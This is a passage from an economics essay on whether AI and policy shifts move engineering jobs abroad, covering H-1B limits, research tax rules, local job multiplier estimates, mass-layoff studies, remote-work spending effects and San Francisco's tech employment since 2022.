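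There is little direct evidence that AI has moved engineering jobs abroad. Raymond and Dillon's estimate for India is too imprecise to show a shift in either direction, and Revelio did not test for AI. AI may have contributed to the growth of capability centres since 2024, when AI tools became much better, but US visa and tax policy also changed in those years.

### Visas

When an American company cannot bring an engineer to Seattle, it can employ the same person in Bangalore or Vancouver. Britta Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, measured how often companies respond to visa limits by hiring abroad. She linked applications for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, to government data on multinationals' foreign affiliates. She used two events largely unrelated to any one company's plans. In 2004, the annual cap on new visas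 fell from 195,000 to 65,000, which most hurt the companies that relied heavily on the visa. In 2007 and 2008, applications so far exceeded the cap that the government allocated visas by lottery, so some companies lost more applicants than others by chance.

For each visa refused, companies hired about 0.4 people abroad, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. The jobs went mainly to Canada, India and China. This is the best causal evidence that skilled work moves abroad for a reason unrelated to AI. It comes from a period when running a distant team was harder, so the response today could well be larger.

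These moves can happen without any American engineer losing a job, since the person hired in Vancouver would otherwise have moved to Seattle. But a Seattle café then misses out on a new customer.

In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. Spread over the visa's usual first term of three years, the fee adds about $33,000 a year. In the earlier example, an engineer's time cost $180,000 a year in Seattle, and the same work cost $210,000 in Bangalore at a friction of 3.5. The fee raises the Seattle cost to $213,000, which makes Bangalore slightly cheaper even without AI. The company can avoid the fee by hiring someone who already lives in America, so this applies only when it wants a particular person from abroad.

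A federal judge upheld the fee in December 2025. The proclamation set it to expire after twelve months, in September 2026, unless the president extended it. The cap, which Congress set at 65,000 visas a year plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees, has no expiry date.

The Reserve Bank's survey fits the idea that visa limits keep Indian engineers in India. Work that Indian staff did on customers' premises abroad brought in $18.4 billion in 2025/26, about 3% less than the year before, while work done remotely grew by about 9%. Exports to the United States grew by nearly 11%, twice as fast as exports elsewhere. But on-site work could decline for many reasons, including its cost, and one year's change cannot isolate the effect of the fee.

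### Taxes

American tax law, by contrast, has favored research done at home. Since 2022, companies have had to deduct the cost of research abroad over 15 years, and for tax purposes research includes software development. They had to deduct the cost of domestic research over five years until a July 2025 law restored the immediate deduction. That law kept the 15-year rule for foreign research.

Delaying a deduction costs a company money because a deduction in 2040 is worth less than one today. With a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate, the 15-year rule adds about 8.5% to the cost of foreign engineering for a company that pays tax in full. In the example where Bangalore costs $150,000 at a friction of 2.5, the rule adds about $12,800, which reduces the saving from moving the job from $30,000 to about $17,200. The rule therefore discourages some moves that would save little, but it leaves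 most of a large pay gap in place.

The Halting International Relocation of Employment (HIRE) Act, which Senator Bernie Moreno introduced in September 2025, would impose a much heavier tax of 25% on payments to foreign persons when the work benefits consumers in the United States. As drafted, it would cover payments to a company's own foreign subsidiary as well as to suppliers. The $150,000 of work in Bangalore would then cost $187,500, more than the $180,000 it costs in Seattle. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, but the chance that it passes gives a company some reason to hesitate before signing a ten-year lease in Hyderabad.

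### Replacement or addition

Revelio found that companies that grow abroad tend to grow at home too, so not every job abroad is one that has left America. But this does not show that hiring abroad helped the staff at home, because successful companies hire in both places.

Headcounts alone cannot show how hiring abroad affected American jobs at the company that had 1,000 staff in 2019, because the effect depends on what it would have done otherwise. The company added 88 jobs abroad, while its American workforce grew by 17%. If it would otherwise have created all 88 jobs in America, its American workforce would have grown by 29%. If it would have grown just as much in total but kept the same split between home and abroad, American growth would have been 21%, so the shift left it with about 30 fewer American jobs. If the cheaper engineers let it launch products that it could not otherwise have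 afforded, American growth without them might have been lower than 17%.

The effect of foreign hiring on American jobs surely differs between companies. A consultancy that opens in São Paulo to advise Brazilian banks takes little work from its New York office and may send it more. A software company that sells mainly to Americans and hires its next 200 engineers in Bangalore has probably hired fewer Americans as a result, even if it lays no one off. To find out which case is more common, researchers need to compare companies that moved work abroad with similar ones that did not, as studies of British firms' services imports have tried to do.

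## How many local jobs depend on an engineer

When the Seattle company hires 200 engineers in Bangalore instead of at home, the effect on Seattle's cafés, cleaners and childminders depends on how many local jobs each engineer supports. Few economists doubt Premise 4, that such jobs exist, but their estimates range from less than one additional job per high-tech job to about five. A city that loses its engineers could therefore lose fewer support jobs than engineering jobs, or several times as many.

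### How one job supports another

*Local Multipliers and Human Capital in the US and Sweden* (Moretti and Thulin, 2012) describes how engineering jobs support other local jobs. When engineers and their employers spend more in Seattle, the businesses that serve them hire more people, who spend some of their own pay nearby.

Rising costs then undo part of the gain. Demand for homes and workers rises, which pushes up rents and wages. A café that has to pay more for its lease and staff hires fewer baristas. A Seattle factory that sells nationwide may shrink because it can't raise its prices to cover higher local costs. This crowding out is worse where builders can't easily add homes or where few workers move in from elsewhere. *Local Multipliers, Mobility, and Agglomeration Economies* finds that the multiplier disappears when labour mobility is low.

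The number of local jobs a worker supports also depends on pay. A well-paid worker has more to spend, and richer households tend to spend a larger share of their income on personal services. This is the main reason to expect an engineer to support more local jobs than a factory worker does.

### From a regression to a number of jobs

Enrico Moretti, who studied the decline of Kodak's Rochester, published the best-known estimate in 2010. He used American census data on more than 200 metropolitan areas for 1980, 1990 and 2000, and asked whether local services grew faster where tradable employment grew faster:

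growth in non-tradable jobs = α + β × growth in tradable jobs + decade effect + error

He counted manufacturing as the tradable sector. The decade effect controls for national booms and slumps, and β is the percentage growth in non-tradable jobs that goes with 1% growth in tradable ones. He converted β into a number of jobs by multiplying it by the ratio of non-tradable to tradable jobs, which was about 4.75. If β is 0.335 and a city has 100,000 tradable jobs and 475,000 non-tradable ones, 1% growth in tradable employment adds 1,000 jobs, and the matching 0.335% growth in non-tradable employment adds about 1,590. The multiplier is therefore 1.59 non-tradable jobs for each tradable job.

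A plain comparison of cities gives a higher β of 0.554, but it doesn't isolate cause and effect, because a well-run city may attract both factories and restaurants even if neither depends on the other. Moretti therefore used a shift-share instrument, which predicts each city's growth from its initial mix of industries and how each industry then fared nationally. A city's current mayor has little influence over either.

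predicted growth = sum over industries of (starting share × national growth)

Suppose computer manufacturing grows by 20% nationally while food processing shrinks by 5%. In a city with 30% of its tradable jobs in computers and 70% in food, tradable jobs should grow by 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5%. In a city with a 10/90 split, they should shrink by 2.5%. If restaurants then do better in the first city, the growth in computer jobs is a likely cause. Moretti's estimate uses only the part of each city's growth in tradable jobs that this prediction explains.

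### Five jobs for every high-tech job

Using the same approach, Moretti estimated that each new high-tech job creates 4.9 additional local jobs. He rounded this to five in his book *The New Geography of Jobs*, in a passage quoted in Brookings' *Multiplier Effects*. He wrote that two of the five are professional jobs, such as doctor and lawyer, and three are jobs such as waiter and store clerk. Apple then employed 12,000 people in Cupertino, and he multiplied that number by five to estimate, without counting actual jobs, that the company accounted for more than 60,000 service jobs in the region.

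The estimate of 4.9 jobs comes from high-tech manufacturing between 1980 and 2000, so it fits the people who made computers and instruments better than the people who write software today. A simple calculation also suggests that it is too high. Suppose an engineer takes home $100,000 and spends half of it on local goods and services, and that a local business needs $75,000 in sales to employ one person. The engineer's spending supports two-thirds of a job. If each local worker also spends $15,000 locally, the total rises to about 0.8 jobs. To reach five, the employer would have to buy about $250,000 of local services a year for each engineer, more than the $180,000 that the engineer's time costs in the earlier example. These figures are invented and leave out local taxes, but more realistic ones would not raise the total to five. Five jobs per engineer is plausible only if the engineer's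 firm also draws other firms to the city.

### What the replication found

Van Dijk (2015), in *Local multipliers in United States cities*, obtained Moretti's files for the main estimate and reproduced the 1.59 exactly. He then disputed several of the choices behind it, and calculated what each change would do on its own:

- Weighting every city by its size at the start of each decade, where Moretti had used its 1990 size for both, lowers the multiplier to 1.49.
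- Leaving a city's own jobs out of the national growth rates lowers it to 1.38. New York had 9% of the country's tradable jobs in 1980, so its local fortunes could pass for a national trend.
- Counting geographically concentrated services such as New York finance as tradable, dropping farming and mining from the non-tradable side, and using the job ratios of both decades lowers it to 1.03.

With all the changes together, the multiplier is 0.84, with a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 1.43.

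Some of the discrepancies look like mistakes. Moretti reported a larger effect for non-durable goods than for durable goods, and van Dijk concludes that he had swapped the two. When Moretti split the additional jobs into skilled and unskilled, he multiplied by the size of the whole non-tradable sector instead of the relevant part, which nearly doubled some of the results.

The original estimate of 2.5 additional jobs for each skilled tradable job is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of half a job to a gain of five and a half. Van Dijk's estimate is 1.5 and is no more precise. He did not replicate the estimate of 4.9 additional jobs for each high-tech job, so his paper weakens that figure only indirectly, by showing how much such estimates depend on the method.

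The 0.84 estimate isn't settled either. *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities* (van Dijk, 2017), by the same economist, finds 1.6 to 1.7 additional jobs per tradable job, close to Moretti's original estimate, and 2.0 to 2.3 for high-wage workers. It finds no significant effect for low-wage tradable jobs.

### Counting the jobs that rising costs destroy

*Local Job Multipliers in the United States* (Bartik and Sotherland, 2019) raises a deeper objection, that Moretti's method misses the effect of new manufacturing jobs on other manufacturing jobs. In its example, a city attracts 1,000 manufacturing jobs, and the higher rents and wages that follow destroy 250 others. Manufacturing grows by 750 jobs, and so do local services. Moretti's method compares the two increases and finds one additional job per manufacturing job. But the 1,000 new jobs produced a net gain of only 500 other jobs,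 or 0.5 each. The method can also underestimate the gain, if a new plant attracts more manufacturers than it drives out.

They avoid the problem by estimating how total local employment responds when national demand grows for what a city produces. They also use much more detailed industry data, because broad categories can understate the demand a city received and so exaggerate the effect of that demand.

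Bartik and Sotherland's published multipliers include the original job, so a multiplier of 2.0 means one additional job, as the Upjohn Institute's *What are realistic job multipliers?* explains. *Realistic Local Job Multipliers* (Bartik and Sotherland, 2019) finds that the average job brings 0.5 additional jobs within a commuting zone, a group of counties that share a labour market. A high-tech job brings 0.7 in a zone with an average share of high-tech employment, and 1.9 in the fifth of zones with the largest share. Many of the additional jobs are in other counties, and the average within a single county is only 0.1.

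Seattle is surely in that top fifth, but 1.9 probably overstates the number of support jobs there. That figure counts every additional job in the area, including engineering jobs at other firms that grow because the cluster grows. In an ordinary city, 0.7 may understate support jobs, because it subtracts jobs lost at other exporters.

In *Local job multipliers revisited*, Osman and Kemeny (2022) find equally low multipliers using a different method. They criticize earlier studies for using arbitrary time periods, samples limited to populous regions and coarse industry categories. After correcting for these problems, they find that each tradable job adds half a non-tradable job and each high-tech job adds less than one. Better-paid industries still support more local jobs. Osman and Kemeny find larger multipliers in larger cities, while Bartik and Sotherland find no difference by size, so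 it is unclear whether a large city would lose more local jobs than a small one for each engineering job that moves away.

The Bay Area Council Economic Institute's *Local Multipliers in the High-Technology Sector* (2022) uses American data from 1999 to 2019 and estimates 4.4 additional jobs per high-tech job, close to Moretti's figure. Its definition of high tech includes software, which makes it more relevant to engineers than Moretti's, though it also includes oil and gas extraction. But the institute belongs to a business group in the region with the most to gain from a large number, and it follows Moretti's method and gives no margin of error. High-tech industries are also small, so converting β into jobs magnifies any error in β. If a city had 40 local jobs for each high-tech job, an error of 0.05 in β would change the estimate by two jobs.

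### Europe

Moretti and Thulin applied a similar method to Sweden between 1995 and 2007, leaving out Stockholm because it is too large for the instrument to work well. They found that each tradable job created about 0.5 additional jobs, a third of the American figure. A high-tech manufacturing job created about one, and a tradable job held by a graduate created about three. Only half of Sweden's high-tech manufacturing workers were graduates, which may explain much of the difference between those two figures. The graduate figure is the most favourable to premise 4, since nearly all engineers are graduates.

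Goos, Konings and Vandeweyer, in *Local high-tech job multipliers in Europe* (2018), studied 227 European Union regions from 2000 to 2010. They counted engineers, scientists and programmers in any industry as high-tech, along with everyone who worked in a high-tech industry. Using an instrument, they estimated that each such job came with 3.9 to 4.4 additional jobs, and about five in some versions. A plain comparison of regions gives only 1.15, so nearly three-quarters of the estimated effect depends on the instrument. In Moretti's American data, the instrument lowered the estimate.

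The European average also combines a multiplier above five in southern Europe with multipliers statistically indistinguishable from zero everywhere else. For the group of northern and western countries that includes Britain, the estimate using both instruments is −0.1, with an interval from about −2.7 to 2.5. Goos and colleagues find larger multipliers in poorer regions and in those with more low-skilled workers, who can fill the new service jobs, so their findings suggest a larger multiplier in Andalusia than in Cambridge.

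*Creative Clusters and Creative Multipliers*, by Gutierrez Posada, Kitsos and colleagues, finds that each creative-industry job in British cities supported at least 1.9 non-tradable jobs between 1998 and 2018. Before 2007, this effect seems to have come more from creative workers' local spending, the mechanism premise 4 relies on, than from visitors.

*Local multipliers* (2019), by What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, averages the earlier studies and reports 0.9 additional jobs per tradable job, 1.9 per tech job and 2.5 per high-skilled job. These averages predate Osman and Kemeny, so they are probably too high. They are still a better guide than the input-output models that consultants often use to promote a project, which trace who buys from whom but ignore rising rents and wages. For jobs created elsewhere in the tradable sector, the modelled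 figure is 0.73 and the measured average is 0.4, according to What Works Growth's *Multipliers from input output analysis tend to overstate any additional local employment*.

The table puts all the estimates on the same footing, as additional jobs with the original job left out.

| Study | Place and period | Per tradable job | Per high-tech or skilled job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti | US, 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 4.9 high-tech, 2.5 skilled |
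| Van Dijk, replication | US, 1980–2000 | 0.84 | 1.5 skilled, not significant |
| Van Dijk, later article | US | 1.6–1.7 | 2.0–2.3 high-wage |
| Bartik and Sotherland | US | 0.5 | 0.7 high-tech, 1.9 in strong clusters |
| Osman and Kemeny | US | 0.5 | under 1 high-tech |
| Bay Area Council Economic Institute | US, 1999–2019 | – | 4.4 high-tech |
| Moretti and Thulin | Sweden, 1995–2007 | 0.5 | 1 high-tech, 3 graduate |
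| Goos and colleagues | EU, 2000–2010 | – | 3.9–5 high-tech |
| Gutierrez Posada and colleagues | UK cities, 1998–2018 | – | at least 1.9 creative |
| What Works Growth | Average of studies | 0.9 | 1.9 tech, 2.5 high-skilled |

### Newer evidence

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the mechanism but don't settle its size. *Where the CHIPS Fall* (Wu and Liu, 2026) compares Phoenix's county in Arizona, where TSMC and Intel are building chip factories, with a weighted blend of similar counties that had no such project. Employment in shops, restaurants and other local services rose 3 to 8% above the comparison, consumer prices and house prices rose by an extra 4 to 5 percentage points, and most unrelated tradable industries stayed flat or shrank. The theory predicts this pattern, but the pandemic disrupted the same industries in the same years, and Wu and Liu call this part of their evidence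 suggestive. Most of the jobs behind the pattern were also in construction and supply, not engineering.

*Breaking Down the US Employment Multiplier Using Micro-Level Data*, a 2025 Bank of Canada study, follows American defence contracts. At first, the contractors' hiring crowded out jobs at other local firms. By the third year, other firms accounted for half of the region's employment gain, or one job for each job added at a contractor.

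The kind of shock matters as well. *A Shock by Any Other Name?*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares economists' main measures of changes in local demand. Shift-share measures like Moretti's are associated with sizeable changes in employment and migration, while trade-based measures are associated with little change in either. This is a reason for caution about offshoring, which is a form of trade.

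### A city that loses 1,000 engineering jobs

Suppose a city loses 1,000 engineering jobs, and each lost job removes as many support jobs as a new engineering job would create. That second assumption may well be wrong.

| Multiplier | Additional jobs per engineer | Support jobs lost | Total jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (Moretti, high-tech) | 4.9 | 4,900 | 5,900 |
| Middle (What Works Growth, tech average) | 1.9 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
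| Low (Bartik and Sotherland, average area) | 0.7 | 700 | 1,700 |

The low figure is the most credible for an ordinary American city, because it comes from the more careful method and is consistent with Osman and Kemeny's findings. The middle figure is a reasonable upper guess for a place like Seattle. The high figure relies on old manufacturing data and a method whose estimates several economists have since revised down, so it shouldn't count for much in an argument about software.

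The 1,000 engineering jobs have to be a net loss. If other employers in the city create 600 engineering jobs because these engineers become available, the net loss is 400 jobs, and the loss of support jobs falls to 280, 760 or 1,960.

The number of local jobs that depend on each job also changes over time. Bartik and Sotherland find that the average new job adds 0.4 other jobs almost immediately and 0.9 after two years, but only 0.5 after five, because higher local costs offset some of the gain. Applied in reverse, these figures imply that losing 1,000 jobs would eliminate about 400 others immediately and 900 within two years. Cheaper rents and labour would then bring back about 400, leaving 500 lost after five years. A count taken after two years would therefore overstate the lasting loss.

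### Which support jobs need the engineers nearby

The multiplier leaves out many of the support jobs inside high-tech firms. Census data classify workers by their employer's industry, so a help-desk technician at a software company counts as a high-tech worker. Goos and colleagues provide rare evidence on these jobs because some of their estimates separate occupations from industries. Each additional engineer, scientist or programmer came with only 0.2 to 0.3 additional jobs for other staff within high-tech industries.

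Most help-desk work can move abroad without the engineers, though someone has to be in the building to replace a broken laptop. Payroll clerks need accurate records and knowledge of local tax law, but they don't have to meet the engineers. Cloud administration is even less tied to the office, since the servers are usually in a data centre far away. AI agents could also do much of this work. Falling help-desk employment in Seattle is therefore poor evidence that the engineers have left.

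Cleaners, guards, canteen staff and equipment maintenance workers have to be on site, and the number of these jobs tends to fall in steps as engineers leave. A building with 360 engineers needs as many guards as one with 400, but if the company gives up the lease, the guards lose their jobs unless a new tenant moves in.

*The Coherence of US cities* (2025), like Jensen and Kletzer, uses geography to identify jobs that serve local demand. Cleaning is very likely one of them, but that shows only that cleaners work where other people work, and a building full of accountants would keep them as busy as a building full of engineers.

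Cafés, childminders and hairdressers also have customers, such as pensioners and tourists, whose money doesn't come from local employers. If the engineers leave, a lunch counter in their office lobby may close within weeks, while a hairdresser in a mixed neighbourhood may hardly notice. The public budgets that pay teachers and bus drivers also draw on other taxpayers and often on grants. Moretti left government employment out of his calculation, so his multiplier is little help with these jobs.

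### Who holds the jobs and what they pay

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median pay for American software developers was about $133,000 in May 2024. It was about $62,000 for computer support specialists, $38,000 for security guards, $36,000 for cleaners, $34,000 for waiters and $32,000 for childcare workers. Computer support is the best paid of these support jobs and the easiest to move abroad or automate. The jobs that have to be done near the customer pay about a quarter of what a developer earns.

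Studies disagree about who gets the additional jobs. Goos and colleagues find that they go mainly to less-skilled workers in local services, which fits Moretti's claim that three out of five go to workers such as waiters and clerks. But in Moretti's own regressions, an additional skilled job in the tradable sector brought two skilled local jobs and almost no unskilled ones. Van Dijk's corrections lower these estimates to 0.8 skilled jobs and slightly below zero unskilled ones, and neither differs significantly from zero. As Grabner notes in *In service of affluence*, research on multipliers has paid little attention to inequality, so the claim that engineers mostly create work for poorer neighbours is less well supported than its popularity suggests.

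Counting jobs also leaves out what the pay can buy. Brugiavini, Di Cataldo and Romani (2025), in *Knowledge economy, internal migration, and local labour markets*, followed Italian private-sector employees from 2005 to 2019. Where knowledge-intensive industries grew, local service workers got more days of work a year, and more of them moved in. After adjustment for the arrival of more productive workers, their wages did not rise, but housing costs did, so their real wages fell. National pay agreements keep Italian wages fairly rigid, so an American barista might do better. Even so, if engineers leave, a barista who keeps her job may find her rent easier to pay.

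## What happens to local services when well-paid workers leave

The estimate for a city that loses 1,000 engineering jobs assumes that losing one such job reduces local service employment by as much as gaining one increases it. Most multipliers come from periods when American cities were, on the whole, growing, and the regressions fit a single number to growing and shrinking cities alike, so they do not test this assumption.

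Losing well-paid jobs probably does less damage to local services at first. When a Seattle company dismisses 100 engineers, the café across the street loses customers the next morning. The childminder near an engineer's home may not be affected for months, because an engineer with severance pay and savings can keep paying for childcare until she finds another job.

Falling rents also limit the loss of local service jobs. A city has to build homes to grow, but it keeps those homes when workers leave. As engineers move out, rents fall until other people move in. The newcomers also use local services such as haircuts, although they probably have less to spend. This takes time because tenants have leases and owners are slow to accept a lower price.

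Other differences make a loss worse. A café pays the same rent whether it sells 200 lunches a day or 160, so losing a fifth of its customers may close it and eliminate all of its jobs. And if employers are reluctant to cut wages, labour costs are slow to fall to a level that might attract other firms to the city.

Much of this does not apply if the company hires in Bangalore and never creates the Seattle jobs. Nobody gets severance pay, and no laid-off engineer becomes available to another Seattle firm. Existing cafés keep their customers, but a second café that the new workers would have supported never opens, and the people it would have employed don't know they missed a job. Studies of layoffs are therefore a weaker guide to this slower kind of offshoring, which is probably more common than dismissals.

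### Mass layoffs and plant closures

Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, used social security records to study 62 mass layoffs in West Germany's tradable sector between 1981 and 2004, each of at least 500 jobs. The plants had 8,123 staff on average and paid 27% more than other plants in their districts. The average layoff removed about 1,700 jobs, or 1.9% of the district's total. The researchers matched each district with one that had similar industries and workers of similar ages and skills but no such layoff, and followed both for four years.

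By the end, the districts with layoffs had 3.7% fewer jobs than their matched districts, nearly twice the initial cut. Other employers accounted for about 35% of the loss. They began to shrink only a year after the layoff, so the layoff was probably the cause, since a regional slump would have affected all employers at once.

Employment fell by 1.4% at non-tradable firms, which include local services, compared with 3.5% at other tradable firms. The non-tradable sector had 54% of local jobs, so its losses came to 0.54 × 1.4 = 0.76% of local employment. The initial cuts were 1.9% of local employment, so about 0.4 non-tradable jobs were lost for each job cut, which is close to the lower multipliers estimated from growth. Firms in the same broad industry as the plant shrank by 5%. If Seattle's software firms depend on one another in the same way, cafés would lose more customers after a large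 departure than the departing company employed.

These figures come from the 2017 draft. The version published in 2020 has since had a correction, so the final ones may differ.

The district's losses were much larger than those of the people who had worked there. Their chance of having a job was only 0.8 percentage points lower after four years, and nearly all of that decline was among workers over 50, whose chance fell by 3.4 points. Younger people found work in other districts, which protected them but took their spending away from the original district's shops. Younger support workers, such as baristas, can presumably move too, so a city can lose many support jobs without leaving as many support workers unemployed.

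In *Locate Your Nearest Exit*, Foote, Grosz and Stevens found that people moving out, fewer people moving in, retirement and disability insurance together explained over half of the fall in the local labour force after mass layoffs in the United States. Local businesses lose the spending of workers who move away, but can still sell to those who retire and stay.

Evidence from actual offshoring in Spain is more reassuring. Jofre Monseny, Sánchez Vidal and Viladecans Marsal (2018), in *Big plant closures and local employment*, studied 45 large factories that closed between 2001 and 2006 because their owners moved production abroad. They compared each location with others that had similar employment levels and trends beforehand. For each job lost in a closure, employment in the local industry fell by only 0.6 to 0.7 jobs, mainly because existing firms nearby expanded. The estimate covers only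 the industry that lost the plant, so it doesn't measure what happened to restaurants. But if local firms offset 30 to 40% of the lost jobs, restaurants would have lost fewer customers than if none of those jobs had been replaced.

vom Berge and Schmillen (2023), in *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment*, used the exact distances between German workplaces and also found that spillovers to other local employers softened the loss. Canadian evidence points the other way. According to *Cultural and public services as factors of city resilience*, which covers 2001 to 2017, closures and cuts at big factories slowed population growth, especially among the young, and considerably reduced employment in other local industries.

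Gathmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement to size, noting that earlier versions of the Spanish study and of vom Berge and Schmillen's study covered much smaller job losses, and not only at dominant employers. When a medium-sized firm closes, its rivals can hire the staff and take over some of the customers, but there may not be enough rivals to do this when the district's best-paying employer cuts 1,700 jobs. On this view, Seattle could quite easily absorb the departure of a 400-person software company, but not a large cut by Microsoft or Amazon.

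All of these studies except the American one are about factories or include many of them, and an engineer's position is different. Helm, Kügler and Schönberg (2025), in *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing and Structural Change*, found that people who lose manufacturing jobs lose considerably more pay than people who lose service jobs. A dismissed engineer may therefore recover more of her old spending than a machinist would. But if she leaves the city, local businesses lose more spending than they would if the machinist left.

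### When the work stays but the office empties

The closest test with knowledge workers came in 2020, when millions of them stopped going to the office within a few weeks. Marketplace (2021) reported that Modern Coffee, a small chain in Oakland, laid off all 22 of its employees. More than a year later, it had reopened two cafés but kept them closed at weekends because downtown was so quiet.

*The Geography of Remote Work* (Althoff, Eckert and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect across American cities. It focused on information, finance, professional services and company management, four groups of industries that employ many people who can work remotely. These industries cluster in dense cities, where over half of all workers were remote in May 2020, compared with just over a fifth in the least dense areas.

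Dense cities also had earlier outbreaks and stricter lockdowns, so simply comparing cities would mix the effects of remote work with those of the pandemic. Althoff and colleagues instead compared neighbourhoods within the same city in the same month. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how much further each measure fell, relative to early 2020, in neighbourhoods where the share of residents working in the four industries was 10 percentage points higher.

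| Further fall, in percentage points | April 2020 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to restaurants, barbers and similar businesses | 13 | 8 |
| Spending on consumer services | 10 | 10 |
| Housing rents | 1 | 5 |

Customers disappeared within weeks, but rents took the rest of the year to fall, as expected if the housing market adjusts slowly. A barista in one of these neighbourhoods could therefore lose her job in April and wait until winter for cheaper housing.

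The estimates imply that visits in New York fell by about 38% in a postcode with none of these workers and by at least 80% on the Upper West Side. Home working may not explain the whole gap, because well-paid residents may also have been more careful about infection. But the results hardly changed when Althoff and colleagues adjusted for local case numbers.

Data on hours worked are suggestive but not conclusive, because they compare cities rather than neighbourhoods. People in the denser half of the country who worked outside the four industries made up only 41% of the workforce but accounted for almost 60% of the hours lost in the year to January 2021. This group included factory workers as well as waiters.

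### Where the lunches went in Britain

In *Remote working and the new geography of local service spending*, De Fraja, Matheson and colleagues (2026) estimated where home workers would spend money on local services such as lunch. They surveyed nearly 35,000 working-age adults about how much they spent near work before the pandemic and how often they expected to work from home after it. They combined the answers with census data on where people live and work in 7,201 neighbourhoods of England and Wales.

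For each neighbourhood they calculated an elasticity:

elasticity = % change in spending on local services ÷ % change in work done there

The elasticity of spending on local services with respect to the amount of work done in a neighbourhood averages 0.246, so if 20% less work takes place there, spending falls by about 5%. The elasticity approaches 1 in financial districts, where office workers are nearly the only customers, so spending there falls by almost the same percentage as work.

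The losses are also much more concentrated than the gains. De Fraja and colleagues project that one neighbourhood in central London, with 9,721 residents, will lose 8,000 service jobs. Offsetting that loss takes the combined gains of the 161 neighbourhoods that gain the most, which are home to more than 1.5 million people.

Adding up their averages gives a loss of about 77,000 jobs in the 1,884 neighbourhoods where less work takes place and a gain of about 69,000 in the other 5,317. The losses and gains nearly balance largely because the calculation assumes that people spend as much when they work at home as they did near the office. If they spend a third less at home, the gains shrink to about 46,000 and the net loss grows from about 8,000 to 31,000. The job figures are projections that assume employment falls in proportion to spending, though some cafés will close before their sales reach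 zero.

Sales moved in the predicted direction. Transactions at Pret A Manger, a sandwich chain, settled above their pre-pandemic level in suburban London and well below it near offices in the City of London. Service firms' revenue fell in most places between 2019 and 2022, but it fell least where the daytime population grew most.

The workers who depend on those sales may live in yet another area. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Right Where You Left Me*, by early 2022 the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits had risen most in ethnically diverse parts of Outer London. One likely reason is that many people who serve central London offices live there, although areas that depend on airports also did badly.

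Home working is a good test of how losing office workers affects a district, but not of how it affects a country, because an engineer who works from a spare room still earns an American or British salary. She buys lunch in the suburbs and still pays for childcare and a cleaner. If the company moves her job to Bangalore, the new engineer buys lunch there. In the British calculation, that would remove the 69,000 gains and leave the 77,000 losses. It would also put at risk spending on cleaning and gardening at home, which De Fraja and colleagues left out because home working doesn't move it. If the engineer who lost the job finds another, much of her spending stays.

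The 2020 shift was also unusually abrupt. If a company instead lets its Seattle office shrink by 5% a year, the landlord has time to find another tenant and the café has time to find other customers.

### San Francisco since 2022

San Francisco lost technology jobs during the largest investment boom in its history. In *AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery* (2026), Ted Egan, the city's chief economist, compared this boom with two earlier ones. The last row of the table is calculated from his figures.

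| | 1997–2000 | 2011–13 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area venture capital, in 2025 dollars | about $130 billion | about $65 billion | $405.5 billion |
| Change in the city's tech jobs | +17,175 | +19,800 | −17,900 |
| Change in all the city's jobs | +42,300 | +87,100 | −46,900 |
| Change in other jobs per tech job | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The 1.6 is not a reliable multiplier for job losses, although it falls between the low and middle estimates from growth. The same calculation gives more than twice as much for 2011 to 2013, when the whole country was recovering from a recession and many of those other jobs would have come back anyway. Between 2023 and 2025, the city's service businesses were also still suffering from empty offices. De Fraja and colleagues cite an estimate by Ramani and Bloom that home working alone would cut spending on local services in San Francisco by 4.6%.

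Egan says the AI boom has had a weak local effect mainly because the rest of the technology sector shrank at the same time and because AI companies employ fewer people for the money they raise. The boom has affected housing most. The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2026) reports that asking rents rose by 14% between March and July 2026. High rents were still a problem at the end of November, when *San Francisco officials want to make life more affordable for residents* (Nguyen, 2026) described local leaders' attempts to make the city affordable for families. Support workers have had fewer tech workers to serve, and they have faced higher rents because some of the remaining tech workers are very well paid.

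White-collar employment in San Francisco recently posted its first annual gain in three years, according to CoStar's *San Francisco office-using employment increased year over year despite tech layoffs* (2026), and the city's unemployment rate had fallen to 3.7% by the summer. Health care and tourism led the gains while tech jobs grew only modestly, so local services recovered partly because they found customers other than tech workers.

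Official job categories make it hard to say more about particular support jobs. Restaurants are grouped with hotels under leisure and hospitality, so jobs added as tourists return can mask restaurant jobs lost when office workers no longer buy lunch nearby. Cleaners and security guards who work for contractors fall under professional and business services, along with consultants and many programmers.

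Office space is a better indicator of demand for cleaners. Between 2023 and 2025, San Francisco's office tenants gave up 7.5 million square feet more than they took on. AI companies have since rented some of it. The vacancy rate has fallen by 3.7 percentage points in a year but is still above 30%.

City revenue is even harder to interpret, because a court ruling or a vote could reduce it even if no engineers left. Randolph (2026) notes in *Rebound* that empty offices reduced the city's tax income as well as the trade of shops and restaurants. But lawsuits over business taxes also put $570 million of general revenue at risk, according to a forecast published by SFMTA, the city's transport agency. The June 2026 ballot also carried competing measures, one to raise business tax revenue and one to lower it.

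### Why the cause is hard to find

A San Francisco café can lose the same customer for several reasons. They differ mainly in what happens to the employer's staff elsewhere.

| Reason | Jobs in San Francisco | The same company's jobs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Offshoring | fall | rise abroad |
| Move to another American city | fall | rise in that city |
| Automation | fall | fall or stay flat |
| High interest rates or earlier overhiring | fall | usually fall too |
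| Home working | unchanged on paper | unchanged |

Some of San Francisco's lost tech jobs appear to have moved elsewhere in the United States. *New York City's Tech Labor Market Has Surpassed San Francisco* (Davis, 2026) reports that New York's tech workforce grew by 8.4% between 2022 and 2025 while San Francisco's shrank. The Bay Area Council Economic Institute's *The Cost of Doing Business* argues that San Francisco's high business taxes drove companies to other parts of the Bay Area, though the institute represents businesses that want lower taxes.

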